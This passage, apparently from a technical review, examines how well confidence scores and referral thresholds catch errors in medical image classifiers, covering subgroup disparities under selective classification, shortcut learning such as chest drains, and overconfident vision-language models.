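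Xu and Fan tested both scores on GLV2, a set of retinal photographs for detecting glaucoma (770 test images), and HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images in seven classes (1,512 test images). The table shows the main results, averaged over three runs. Rate-in is a version of Monte Carlo dropout that adds dropout to a trained network and adjusts the dropout for each image. The Bayesian network learns a distribution for its weights.

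| | Glaucoma: accuracy | Glaucoma: failure AUROC | Glaucoma: AURC | Skin: accuracy | Skin: failure AUROC | Skin: AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, aleatoric | 0.909 | 0.870 | 0.018 | 0.821 | 0.769 | 0.067 |
| CUPID, epistemic | 0.909 | 0.769 | 0.034 | 0.821 | 0.855 | 0.047 |
| Rate-in | 0.909 | 0.815 | 0.024 | 0.821 | 0.846 | 0.048 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.768 | 0.027 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.076 |
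| Bayesian network | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.025 | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.096 |

The comparison omits maximum softmax, although the finished classifier already provides it, so the results cannot show whether CUPID beats it. Monte Carlo dropout is a poor substitute here because Xu and Fan used a separate network whose only dropout layer, at the end, switched off just 3% of the units.

The classifiers also differ in accuracy, which affects AURC. On skin lesions, the dropout network got 23.5% of images wrong, compared with 17.9% for CUPID's classifier. AUGRC, calculated from accuracy and failure AUROC, is 0.058 for dropout and 0.037 for CUPID's epistemic score. If the dropout network had matched the accuracy of CUPID's classifier and kept its own failure AUROC, its AUGRC would have been 0.041. About four-fifths of CUPID's advantage over dropout therefore comes from its classifier's higher accuracy.

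Rate-in is a fairer comparison because it used the same classifier as CUPID. On skin lesions, the better CUPID score leads by only 0.009 in failure AUROC and 0.001 in AURC, so the two are practically tied. On glaucoma, it leads by 0.055 in failure AUROC, but the classifier made only about 70 errors there, so each value has a margin of error of roughly ±0.03 to ±0.05.

Which of CUPID's two scores works better also depends on the dataset. The aleatoric score is best on glaucoma but worse than dropout, Rate-in and the Bayesian network on skin lesions. The epistemic score is best on skin lesions but no better than dropout on glaucoma. Xu and Fan attribute this to noisier photographs in the glaucoma dataset and more classes, of very unequal size, in the skin dataset. That is plausible, but they cannot confirm it with two datasets. A hospital would have to choose a score before knowing which works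 better. It could compare them on labelled validation images, but the skin dataset has only 193, of which perhaps 35 are misclassified.

When Xu and Fan moved the module from the end of the network to an earlier stage, the epistemic score's failure AUROC on skin lesions rose from 0.855 to 0.901, so earlier features may carry signs of error that later layers lose. But AURC worsened from 0.047 to 0.058 with the same classifier, which suggests that a few more errors received very high confidence.

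### Other medical scorers from 2025 and 2026

Test-time augmentation does better on the first of these checks than on the other two. Jebeli and colleagues compared it with maximum softmax from the same network, but its gains did not extend to every retinal disease and may come partly from changed predictions. The 2026 brain tumour study that favoured dropout entropy fails the first check because it had no working single-pass baseline.

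The perturbation consistency study included a proper softmax baseline and found that a rival scorer can help when something has distorted the softmax output. On everyday photographs with added noise, the consistency signals contained information about errors that the logit margin lacked, and the gain grew as the softmax became more overconfident. The gain did not carry over to kinds of image damage missing from the training data, so a hospital could not count on it for an unfamiliar scanner.

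Consistency was also much better than maximum softmax at detecting attacks in which somebody changes the pixels very slightly to fool the classifier. Its AUROC for separating attacked from clean images was 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax. A value below 0.5 means attacked images usually had higher softmax confidence than clean ones.

Stable predictions can also be wrong. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, many of the classifiers' wrong predictions stayed the same under all the mild changes, partly because the training and test sets had different proportions of each diagnosis. Correcting for this difference closed about 40% of the gap between the classifiers' accuracy and their average consistency. The paper recommends maximum softmax or the logit margin for ordinary images, and consistency checks only where there is reason to think confidence itself is corrupted.

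### When the confidence is a stated number

Vision-language models reply in text to an image and a written question, and can also give a numerical confidence when asked. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six of these models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 4,032 brain MRI slices from 250 people and on 70 control images. The multiple-choice questions asked about the type of scan, the viewing plane, whether the image showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and which side it was on. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

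The models answered almost everything, and between 51% and 67% of their answers were right. Their mean confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. Between 33% and 46% of all answers were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.80. Depending on the model, 73% to nearly 100% of the errors would have passed a confidence threshold of 0.80 and become silent failures.

Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model and also the most confident when it was wrong, at 0.968 on average. Its right answers cannot have scored much higher, because expected calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.670 and a calibration error of 0.307, the model's mean confidence was at most 0.977, so its right answers averaged at most 0.981. By the same calculation, the other five models were on average at most 0.06 more confident in their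 right answers than in their wrong ones. MedGemma-4B, a medically trained version of Gemma-3-4B, was better than the original at detecting tumours but slightly more confident in its errors.

These results test the confidence number stated in the model's reply, not its softmax scores. The model generates that number like any other text. Separately, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, including the letters of the multiple-choice options. A model could write "95" while giving its chosen letter a probability of only 0.55. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues chose to audit the stated number because that is what a user sees, and did not examine the internal probabilities.

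The audit also does not report failure AUROC. The averages suggest that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, but they do not determine how well it ranks them. For a like-for-like test, researchers could rescale the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to 1, use the largest as maximum softmax, and compare its failure AUROC with that of stated confidence on the same answers.

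## What does a confidence threshold do to patients in a hidden subgroup?

A confidence threshold usually makes the accepted predictions more accurate on average. Patients in a hidden subgroup may benefit much less, and their accepted predictions can be wrong more often than without the threshold. The effect depends largely on how accurate the classifier is for that subgroup before the threshold is applied. Hospitals rarely know this accuracy because they would have to identify the subgroup before they could measure it.

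### Finding the group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three methods to look for hidden subgroups. One was schema completion, in which experts list the subtypes of a disease in advance and label them in the test images. It showed that the hip-fracture classifier had trouble with subtle fractures and found only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, compared with 98.1% of all fractures.

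Researchers also applied schema completion to MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. A classifier's AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels called only 60% of the degenerative cases abnormal, so the classifier had learned from labels that were often wrong for this group. Schema completion relies on experts to list the subtypes, so it cannot find any they leave out.

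In error auditing, a clinician looks through the classifier's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist audited the ChestX-ray14 classifier and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, which revealed an AUROC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Positive predictions were right 90% of the time in the drain group and 60% in the group without. Group size may explain part of this difference in precision. Cases with drains outnumbered the others four to one, so if both groups shared the same false positives, the larger group would have higher precision even with equal sensitivity.

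The third method uses an algorithm to search for groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided the pneumothorax images into clusters with similar internal features, then compared the clusters' error rates. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method did not separate the known subtypes in MURA, where hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one. Even when clustering works, a clinician has to look at the images to identify the group.

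Newer search methods also find groups that are not identified in patient records. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92 across the groups it discovered, although differences in disease prevalence may explain part of the range. In one discovered group, the classifier reported an enlarged heart for almost every patient, with a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 1.7%. Among the recorded patient groups, the largest disparity was for Black patients, for whom specificity was 5 percentage points below average and sensitivity was 13 points above average.

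These studies measured classifiers without a confidence threshold. Because a hidden subgroup has a higher error rate than other patients, and referral removes errors, one might expect referral to help that subgroup most.

### Pleural effusion without a support device

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this expectation on five datasets, one of them medical. The medical task was to find pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest drain, so a visible tube can act as a shortcut. The researchers selected a subset of CheXpert in which effusions and support devices went together even more often than in the full collection. A classifier that relied on the device would do well on two groups of patients and badly on the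 other two:

| | Support device visible | No support device |
|---|---|---|
| **Effusion** | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| **No effusion** | Shortcut gives the wrong answer | Shortcut gives the right answer |

The patients in the top right cell matter most because they have an effusion that nobody has drained. All of them have the disease, so the classifier's accuracy for this group equals its sensitivity.

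Jones and colleagues scored each prediction by maximum softmax and, separately, by Monte Carlo dropout. They then gradually raised the confidence threshold and recalculated the accuracy of the accepted predictions in each group. In their summary for the Stanford AI Lab blog, they report that average accuracy rose reliably as coverage fell. Accuracy in the worst group rose by no more than 10 percentage points until so few cases were left that the results became noisy. Referral did not appreciably improve accuracy for patients with an untreated effusion.

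Results varied across the non-medical datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to classify celebrities' hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system accepted fewer cases. On MultiNLI, which tests how two sentences relate, worst-group accuracy rose slowly but stayed below 80% until the system accepted only a very small fraction of cases. Average accuracy rose in all five datasets, so anyone who plotted only the average would have seen nothing wrong in any of them.

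The researchers deliberately strengthened the link between devices and effusions, so the effect in an ordinary hospital may differ in size from the one on CheXpert. But the experiment shows that the two most widely used scorers can fail to protect a group of patients when the classifier's errors on them come from a shortcut.

### Why referral can lower a group's accuracy

To explain the results, Jones and colleagues use a quantity called the margin. It equals the confidence of a prediction if the prediction is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confident correct prediction has a large positive margin, a doubtful one has a margin near 0, and a confident error has a large negative margin. The system accepts every case whose margin is at least τ or at most −τ, where τ is the threshold. The accuracy of the accepted predictions is therefore

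P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Suppose a classifier assesses 10,000 patients, 9,500 from a majority group and 500 from a hidden minority. Margins are normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 1.5 in the majority and −0.5 in the minority. Confidence is measured on a scale that starts at 0, when the two classes tie, and has no upper limit. The gap between the two logits is one such scale, and it ranks cases in the same order as maximum softmax probability. A gap of 1 corresponds to a maximum softmax probability of 0.73.

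| | Majority (9,500 patients) | Minority (500 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no referral | 8,865 | 154 |
| Wrong, no referral | 635 | 346 |
| Accuracy, no referral | 93% | 31% |
| Right and accepted, threshold 1 | 6,569 | 33 |
| Wrong and accepted, threshold 1 | 59 | 154 |
| Accuracy of accepted predictions | 99% | 18% |
| Share of patients referred | 30% | 62% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases average accuracy from 90% to 97% but reduces the minority's accuracy from 31% to 18%. The system refers minority patients twice as often as majority patients, but most of the predictions it still accepts for them are wrong. Staff who looked only at referral rates might think that minority patients were being handled with extra care.

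A smaller step, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1, shows why. The system then refers cases with margins just above and just below 0. About as many of these predictions are right as wrong (17 and 18 in the minority). But the minority has only 154 right predictions, against 346 wrong ones, so it loses 11% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, and accuracy on the remaining cases falls. In the majority, the same step removes 1.5% of the right predictions and 18% of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises.

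Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a large family of margin distributions, those that are symmetric around their average and "left-log-concave". Left-log-concave means that in the left half of the distribution, each further step to the left removes a larger share of the remaining tail. The normal distribution is one example. For these distributions, raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if it was at least 50% without referral, and never raises it if it was below 50%.

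The theorem predicts a better outcome for some hidden subgroups. The hip-fracture classifier found 90% of subtle fractures, far above the theorem's 50% cutoff, so referral should help those patients if their margins are roughly symmetric. The keratoses in the dermoscopy benchmark are a more doubtful case, because the classifier may have been wrong on about half of them or more.

The classifier's accuracy on the worst group in the CheXpert experiment was also above 50% before referral. But the group's margins had a skew of −0.33, meaning a longer tail of confident errors than a symmetric distribution has, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. This fits the small observed gain. A hospital therefore can't assume a group will benefit much just because the classifier is right about most of its members.

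### How much should the group have gained?

A group that starts with low accuracy has many errors to remove, so its accuracy should rise quickly if referral treats all groups alike. Jones and colleagues made this precise with a group-agnostic reference, which accepts as many right predictions and as many wrong ones as the real system, so average accuracy and coverage are unchanged. In the reference, the chance that a prediction is accepted depends only on whether it is right or wrong, not on the patient's group.

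In the example, the threshold of 1 accepts 73% of all correct predictions and 22% of all wrong ones. If it accepted the same shares in the minority, it would accept 113 correct predictions and 75 wrong ones, an accuracy of 60%. It actually accepts only 22% of the minority's correct predictions and 45% of its wrong ones, so the accuracy is 18%.

The gap remains when the classifier does better on the minority. In the next table, only the minority's average margin changes.

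| Minority's average margin | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Group-agnostic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 93% |

In the last row, referral raises the minority's accuracy by 13 percentage points, but an even-handed scorer would have raised it by 24. Without that reference, the 13-point gain would look like a success.

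The real scorers fell below the reference because both maximum softmax and Monte Carlo dropout were disproportionately overconfident on errors from the worst groups. A shortcut could easily cause this if the classifier treats the absence of a device as strong evidence against an effusion. Averaging dropout passes does not help if every pass relies on the same shortcut.

The reference is a neutral standard that a scorer could beat by assigning especially low confidence to predictions for the minority. To do so, it would need some information that identifies the group.

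### Fewer silent failures, but less reliable predictions

Referral can reduce harm to patients even when accuracy among accepted predictions falls. In the example, 346 of the 500 minority patients get a wrong prediction that nobody checks if there is no threshold, compared with 154 at a threshold of 1. If clinicians read the referred cases correctly, 192 minority patients are better off.

Whether the threshold increases inequality also depends on the measure. The gap in accuracy between the groups widens from 62 to 81 percentage points. Generalized risk, calculated within each group, falls from 69% to 31% in the minority and from 6.7% to 0.6% in the majority. The difference between these risks therefore halves, but the ratio of the minority's risk to the majority's rises from 10 to 50.

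The benefit of referral also depends on what clinicians do with the referred cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The researchers used the model's known accuracy to choose which predictions to withhold, so the result does not depend on the quality of a scorer. The model's accuracy averaged 10% on the 28 predictions they selected to withhold and 91% on the other 107, which they always showed. Withholding the poor predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives. An untreated effusion the classifier misses is also a false negative, so referring the patient helps only if the clinician then sees the fluid.

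### Training for the worst group

Jones and colleagues found that the most promising remedy was to change the classifier before adding a threshold. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which calculates the training loss for each group and minimises the largest. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can be low even when the classifier performs poorly on a small group.

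When group DRO had brought the groups to similar accuracies without referral, the threshold improved them at roughly the same rate. In the margin example, suppose retraining gave both groups an accuracy of 90%, with the same normal distribution of margins. At a threshold of 1, accuracy among accepted predictions would be 98% in each group. Silent failures would fall from 154 to about 6 in the minority and rise from 59 to about 107 in the majority, where retraining had lowered accuracy. The total would still fall by almost half.

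Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. For the effusion task, each image needs a label for support devices as well as one for effusion. Somebody must know that the device is a problem before training starts, and labelling it in a large collection can be expensive. A hidden subgroup has no such labels by definition, so a hospital would first have to find the group by one of the methods that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe, and then label it in the training data. They labelled drains only in the test set, which is enough to measure the problem but not to train with group DRO.

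A confidence score can also detect errors better in one subgroup than in another, even when both have the same accuracy before referral. For example, two groups can both have an accuracy of 80% while one has its errors near a margin of 0 and the other has confident errors. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) therefore evaluates fairness methods separately on the model's performance in each subgroup and on its uncertainty estimates there.

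### Referral by age, sex, race and scanner

Most medical studies of referral by group use categories that hospitals already record. A classifier's sensitivity can differ between these categories before any cases are referred. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained chest X-ray classifiers and compared their sensitivity across patient groups. In one dataset, sensitivity for pneumonia differed by 44 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values, and the average difference over 14 labels was 23 points. Some of the groups were very small, which makes large differences more likely.

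Rejecting uncertain cases can widen performance gaps between patient groups. *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021) tested four uncertainty scores, including maximum softmax and predictive entropy, on a classifier that rated breast density. It measured performance by kappa, the agreement with reference ratings beyond chance. As the system rejected more uncertain cases, overall performance improved but the disparity between racial groups grew. Predictive variance, which measures how much repeated predictions for the same image differ, had significantly lower disparities by race and by scanner than the other scores and was the most stable as the threshold changed.

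At a 20% threshold, the four scores performed similarly overall, so a hospital could not have used average performance to choose among them. The study found no significant relationship between race and uncertainty. Comparing confidence between groups is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the accuracy of each group's accepted predictions.

A better scorer can improve results for every group and still widen the gap between groups. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) compared a new model, MedCertAIn, with an existing one, MedFuse. Both use more than one kind of clinical data to predict whether a patient will get worse. Selective AUROC usually means the diagnostic AUROC averaged over a range of referral rates.

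| Age group | MedFuse, AUROC | MedFuse, selective AUROC | MedCertAIn, AUROC | MedCertAIn, selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–45 | 0.803 | 0.559 | 0.824 | 0.723 |
| 45–60 | 0.788 | 0.554 | 0.811 | 0.730 |
| Over 60 | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.832 | 0.863 |

MedCertAIn improved on MedFuse in every figure for every age group, but the gap in selective AUROC between the best and worst age groups grew from 0.077 to 0.140. Under the usual definition, referral based on MedCertAIn's scores raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.863 for patients over 60 but lowered it by 0.08 to 0.10 in the two younger groups. Men and women had almost the same results with both models.

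As in the retinal studies, a falling AUROC does not necessarily mean more errors among accepted cases. *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (2023) also found that AUROC fell as more cases were referred, but average accuracy did not. The age comparison would be easier to interpret if it included the number of silent failures in each group.

### Designs that might keep the groups level

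Little direct evidence shows that referral narrows a gap between patient groups. Some recent work instead tries to make predictions equally reliable for each group through conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels rather than a single one. Developers use labelled cases to choose how large the sets should be so that, for example, 90% of them contain the right label. A clinic could accept the prediction when the set has one label and refer the case when it has several.

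A guarantee of 90% for the whole population can hide a failing group. It would hold if the prediction sets contained the right label for 93% of patients in a group making up nine-tenths of the population, but for only 63% of the rest. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a method meant to reduce such imbalances without requiring patients' sensitive attributes. That would suit hidden subgroups better than group DRO, but the method was developed with hospital records from MIMIC-IV and still needs to be tested on groups such as untreated effusions.

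*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports that, on oral-cancer and skin-lesion images, the share of prediction sets containing the right label stayed fairly stable across most groups, including those defined by age, gender and lesion type. The average set size varied more. If a clinic referred patients with larger sets, the harder groups would get more referrals, which is safer than more silent failures. But all these groups were recorded in the data, so the result does not show that a hidden group would be protected.

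*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes PecMan, a system that makes fairness part of the referral decision. It sends each skin image to a clinician or to one of two classifiers, each specialised in one patient group. When the system handled about half the images automatically, 35% of all images went to the classifier for the patient's own group and 15% to the other. Each classifier also performed adequately on the other group, so sending an image to the wrong one need not cause an error. Building a separate classifier for each group requires group labels, so this method again excludes groups that nobody has identified.

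More referrals for one group can be a disadvantage too. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a neutral uncertainty threshold can have discriminatory effects under UK law, because it sends some groups into a slower and less consistent process more often. They consider showing the prediction with a warning legally preferable to withholding it. Their cases are consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, where the outcome is in the future and the human decision-maker can't observe it either. A radiologist may be able to see the effusion on a referred X-ray, so referral is more likely to help in medicine. But if the queue is long, a group referred twice as often also waits more often.

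### Looking for the group among accepted errors

A threshold can also help a hospital find a hidden subgroup, because it concentrates that group's errors among the silent failures. In the margin example, minority patients account for 35% of all errors without referral but 72% of the silent failures at a threshold of 1. An auditor would see the pattern more easily by reviewing only the silent failures than by reviewing every error.

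To find about 50 silent failures at this threshold, the hospital would need reference labels for roughly 1,600 accepted cases. Around 36 of the 50 would come from the minority. If those 36 were all untreated effusions, a radiologist would probably notice that none of their images showed a drain. The pattern would be harder to spot if the classifier did better on the minority. With an average margin of 0.5 in the minority, it would make up 36% of the silent failures, still well above its 5% share of the patients.

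## Does any scorer catch errors caused by shortcuts?

There is little evidence that any of the usual scorers reliably catches errors caused by shortcuts. A classifier that relies on a shortcut gets both its label and its confidence from the same cue, so when the cue is misleading, the prediction can be wrong and the confidence still high. A scorer can catch such an error only if it uses some information besides the cue.

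### How the cue supplies the confidence

An extreme example is a classifier that detects pneumothorax only by looking for a chest drain. Suppose it learns from 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show a pneumothorax. Forty of those 50 patients have a drain, the same 80% share that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in ChestX-ray14. Another 19 patients have a drain but no pneumothorax, perhaps because the lung has re-expanded or the drain treats a pleural effusion.

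Training moves the softmax output towards the share of each diagnosis among patients with the same cue. Of the 59 patients with a drain, 40 (68%) have a pneumothorax. Of the 941 without a drain, 931 (99%) do not. On 1,000 new patients with the same mix, a confidence threshold of 0.80 would give these results:

| | Patients | Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 40 | Right | 0.68 | Referred |
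| Pneumothorax, no drain | 10 | Wrong | 0.99 | Silent failure |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 19 | Wrong | 0.68 | Referred |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 931 | Right | 0.99 | Accepted |

The classifier gives its highest confidence to the ten patients with an untreated pneumothorax because almost everyone else without a drain has no pneumothorax. Clinicians see all 59 patients who already have a drain and none of these ten. The usual measures don't reveal this problem, since calibration is perfect, failure AUROC is 0.81 and selective risk is only 1.1%.

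The film of the healthy lung with a drain goes to a clinician here only because a drain was just a moderately reliable sign of pneumothorax in training. If 2 patients without a pneumothorax, rather than 19, had a drain, the confidence for any film with a drain would be 40/42, or 0.95, and the false alarm would also be a silent failure.

Real classifiers also use signs of the disease, such as the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. In the example, a missing drain puts the logit for "no pneumothorax" ahead by 4.5. If the line reduces that lead by 1, confidence in the wrong answer falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. The case falls below the threshold only if the line reduces the lead by more than 3.1, and a reduction of more than 4.5 makes the prediction correct. Referral therefore catches the error only when the classifier gives signs of the disease enough weight to bring its confidence below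 the threshold, but too little to correct the prediction.

### Medical classifiers learn shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the chest-drain test with classifiers trained on CheXpert. Each test set had 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and only the share of pneumothorax patients with a drain changed. These are the diagnostic AUROCs after training on 24,000 images:

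| Pneumothorax patients in the test set | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The gap was almost twice as large at the new site. On CheXpert, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap only a little, from 0.104 to 0.080. Some of the gap may reflect the disease itself, because patients without a drain may have smaller pneumothoraces. None of the test patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, so the test could not measure how often a drain causes a false alarm.

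A shortcut is harder to find when nobody knows what to look for. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays from PadChest, another public collection, with the lungs covered. Even with a black box over the whole lung area, the networks detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray projection. For all five findings studied, networks trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs.

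A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs masked out recognised only 2 of the 35 findings in them. One was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible. The networks may have succeeded on some images for a similar reason, because fluid around the lungs can also extend beyond the mask. But this is unlikely to explain all of their success, since a trained reader recognised so few findings.

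The same test can also miss a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma with the optic disc covered, and the AUROC fell to 0.58 or lower, as it should for a classifier that uses the disc. When they uncovered only the disc and made the visible area slightly larger in one class, the AUROC reached 1.0. The network was apparently using the size of the disc, which does not indicate glaucoma by itself. An explanation map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the output, would highlight the disc and look reassuring.

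Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, deliberately created strong shortcuts. In one task, pleural effusion was linked to the patient's sex in 95% of the training X-rays. In the other, retinal scans with drusen (deposits under the retina) usually had a synthetic noise pattern. They tested the networks on the standard test set, a set with no link between the cue (sex or noise) and the disease, and a set with the link reversed.

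| Diagnostic AUROC | Standard | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Effusion, rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Effusion, rebalancing and disentanglement | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Drusen, ordinary training | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Drusen, rebalancing | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Drusen, rebalancing and disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

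The network had learned the noise pattern, but its AUROC of 0.99 on the standard test set would have satisfied most developers. Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often. Disentanglement splits the network's features into one part for the disease and one for the cue, then penalises any statistical dependence between them. The version in the table measures that dependence by distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are independent.

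Models with similar AUROCs can differ in how much shortcut information their features contain. On the effusion task, a simple classifier predicted the patient's sex from the disease features with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination (chance is 50%).

These three studies measured how well the classifiers separate disease from no disease. None tested a confidence scorer, so they show that the shortcuts exist but not how many of the resulting errors a scorer would miss.

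### One network, with or without dropout

Maximum softmax can catch a shortcut error only if the signs of the disease bring the logits back towards each other, as in the example above. Entropy, DOCTOR and maximum logit have the same limitation because they use the same logits. Shin and Kim point out that the logits leave out much of the information in the features. In a vision transformer with 768 features, there are 767 independent directions in which a small change to the features has almost no effect on maximum softmax. If the network detects the edge of the collapsed lung but its last layer makes little use of it, the score hardly changes.

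Monte Carlo dropout would help if some passes lost the information about the drain but kept the signs of the disease, since those passes would give a different answer. Dropout training probably makes this less likely, because it spreads information about the drain over many units, so most passes retain it. In the CheXpert experiment in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, neither maximum softmax nor dropout helped much with patients who had an untreated effusion, which fits this explanation.

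*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) shows how confident vision-language models can be in wrong answers about pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa asked five small open models about 864 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, half of them with a pneumothorax. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, answered "no" every time. Kale and Bajwa took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the start of each answer, which gives a maximum softmax for the two options, whereas the audit of brain MRI questions described earlier used only the confidence that the models stated in words.

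On X-rays with a pneumothorax, Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of 0.026, so at least 87% of the cases it missed must have had a confidence above 0.80. A threshold of 0.80 would not have flagged them. HuatuoGPT leaned less strongly toward "no", giving "yes" an average probability of 0.253.

Kale and Bajwa also report how well these probabilities separate X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. Both models always answered "no", so they were wrong on every X-ray with a pneumothorax and right on all the others. The reported AUROCs, 0.586 for Qwen and 0.641 for HuatuoGPT, are therefore also the failure AUROCs of maximum softmax. Referring the least confident answers would have worked only slightly better than referring at random.

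The result held for Qwen under four prompts. It also held for both models on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists outlined each pneumothorax. Both models missed all 432 cases there. A Qwen model with ten times as many parameters found only 4% of the pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14, but Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from the same base as HuatuoGPT, found 67%. Kale and Bajwa do not establish the cause, so the study is evidence that softmax can miss confident errors, but it does not show that a shortcut produced them.

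### Ensembles that disagree, and ensembles that don't

A deep ensemble catches a shortcut error if its members disagree when the cue is missing or misleading. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested this on handwritten digits. They trained ensembles of three small networks to sort digits into three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. In some training sets, they coloured the images red, green or blue according to the group, so that a network could answer from the colour alone. They then showed the ensembles uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from all the training sets.

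When 95% or all of the training images were coloured, the ensemble members were each nearly certain of their answers but disagreed almost completely. In the extreme case, the three members give probabilities of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average is one third for each group, so mean softmax is only 0.33 and mutual information is at its maximum. A system that used either score would refer the image, although every network was confident. Ensembles trained without colours showed a wide range of confidence and disagreement.

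When Wimmer and colleagues replaced the full colouring with a less conspicuous cue, a single coloured pixel in the corner, the ensemble's members disagreed less. When every training image had the pixel, they began to agree again later in training. An ensemble whose members agree on a wrong answer gives it high confidence, just as a single network would.

Wimmer and colleagues argue that networks disagree because at most one can have learned the true pattern, while the others follow false ones. But they do not show which cue each network used. All three may have learned the colour and then reacted differently to an image without it. Their plots also cover only the least confident fifth of predictions, so they provide less evidence about the cases a threshold would accept.

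The digits are simpler than chest X-rays, but a more important difference is that a missing colour does not point to any of the three groups, while a missing drain points strongly to "no pneumothorax". Each member of an ensemble sees thousands of X-rays with neither a drain nor a pneumothorax in training, so members that rely on the drain should agree on the wrong answer when a pneumothorax has no drain. A 5 in the colour of the digits 1 to 3 would be a closer comparison, but the experiment did not include one.

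The effect was weaker even on uncoloured test images when they showed digits from the three trained groups. After training on fully coloured images, the ensemble classified only 41% of these correctly (guessing would give 33%), but its members generally disagreed less than they did on the zeros. The digit results may apply better to cues that disappear altogether at a new hospital, such as printed marks that identify the ward, but there is still no direct evidence for this from scans.

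### When the features look ordinary

Feature-space distance would help if an image looked unusual for its predicted class. An untreated pneumothorax misclassified as normal may not look unusual, because the film looks much like the many normal films that also lack a drain. Likewise, a healthy lung with a drain may have features close to those of a treated pneumothorax. The malignant lesions that Bungert and colleagues found with SF-Visuals deep inside the benign cluster pose the same difficulty.

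The features may still contain useful information that the last layer doesn't use. Shin and Kim built a scorer called CANARY to find it. CANARY removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, since these mainly separate the classes and duplicate what softmax already measures. It then measures the distance between the remainder and correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with maximum softmax.

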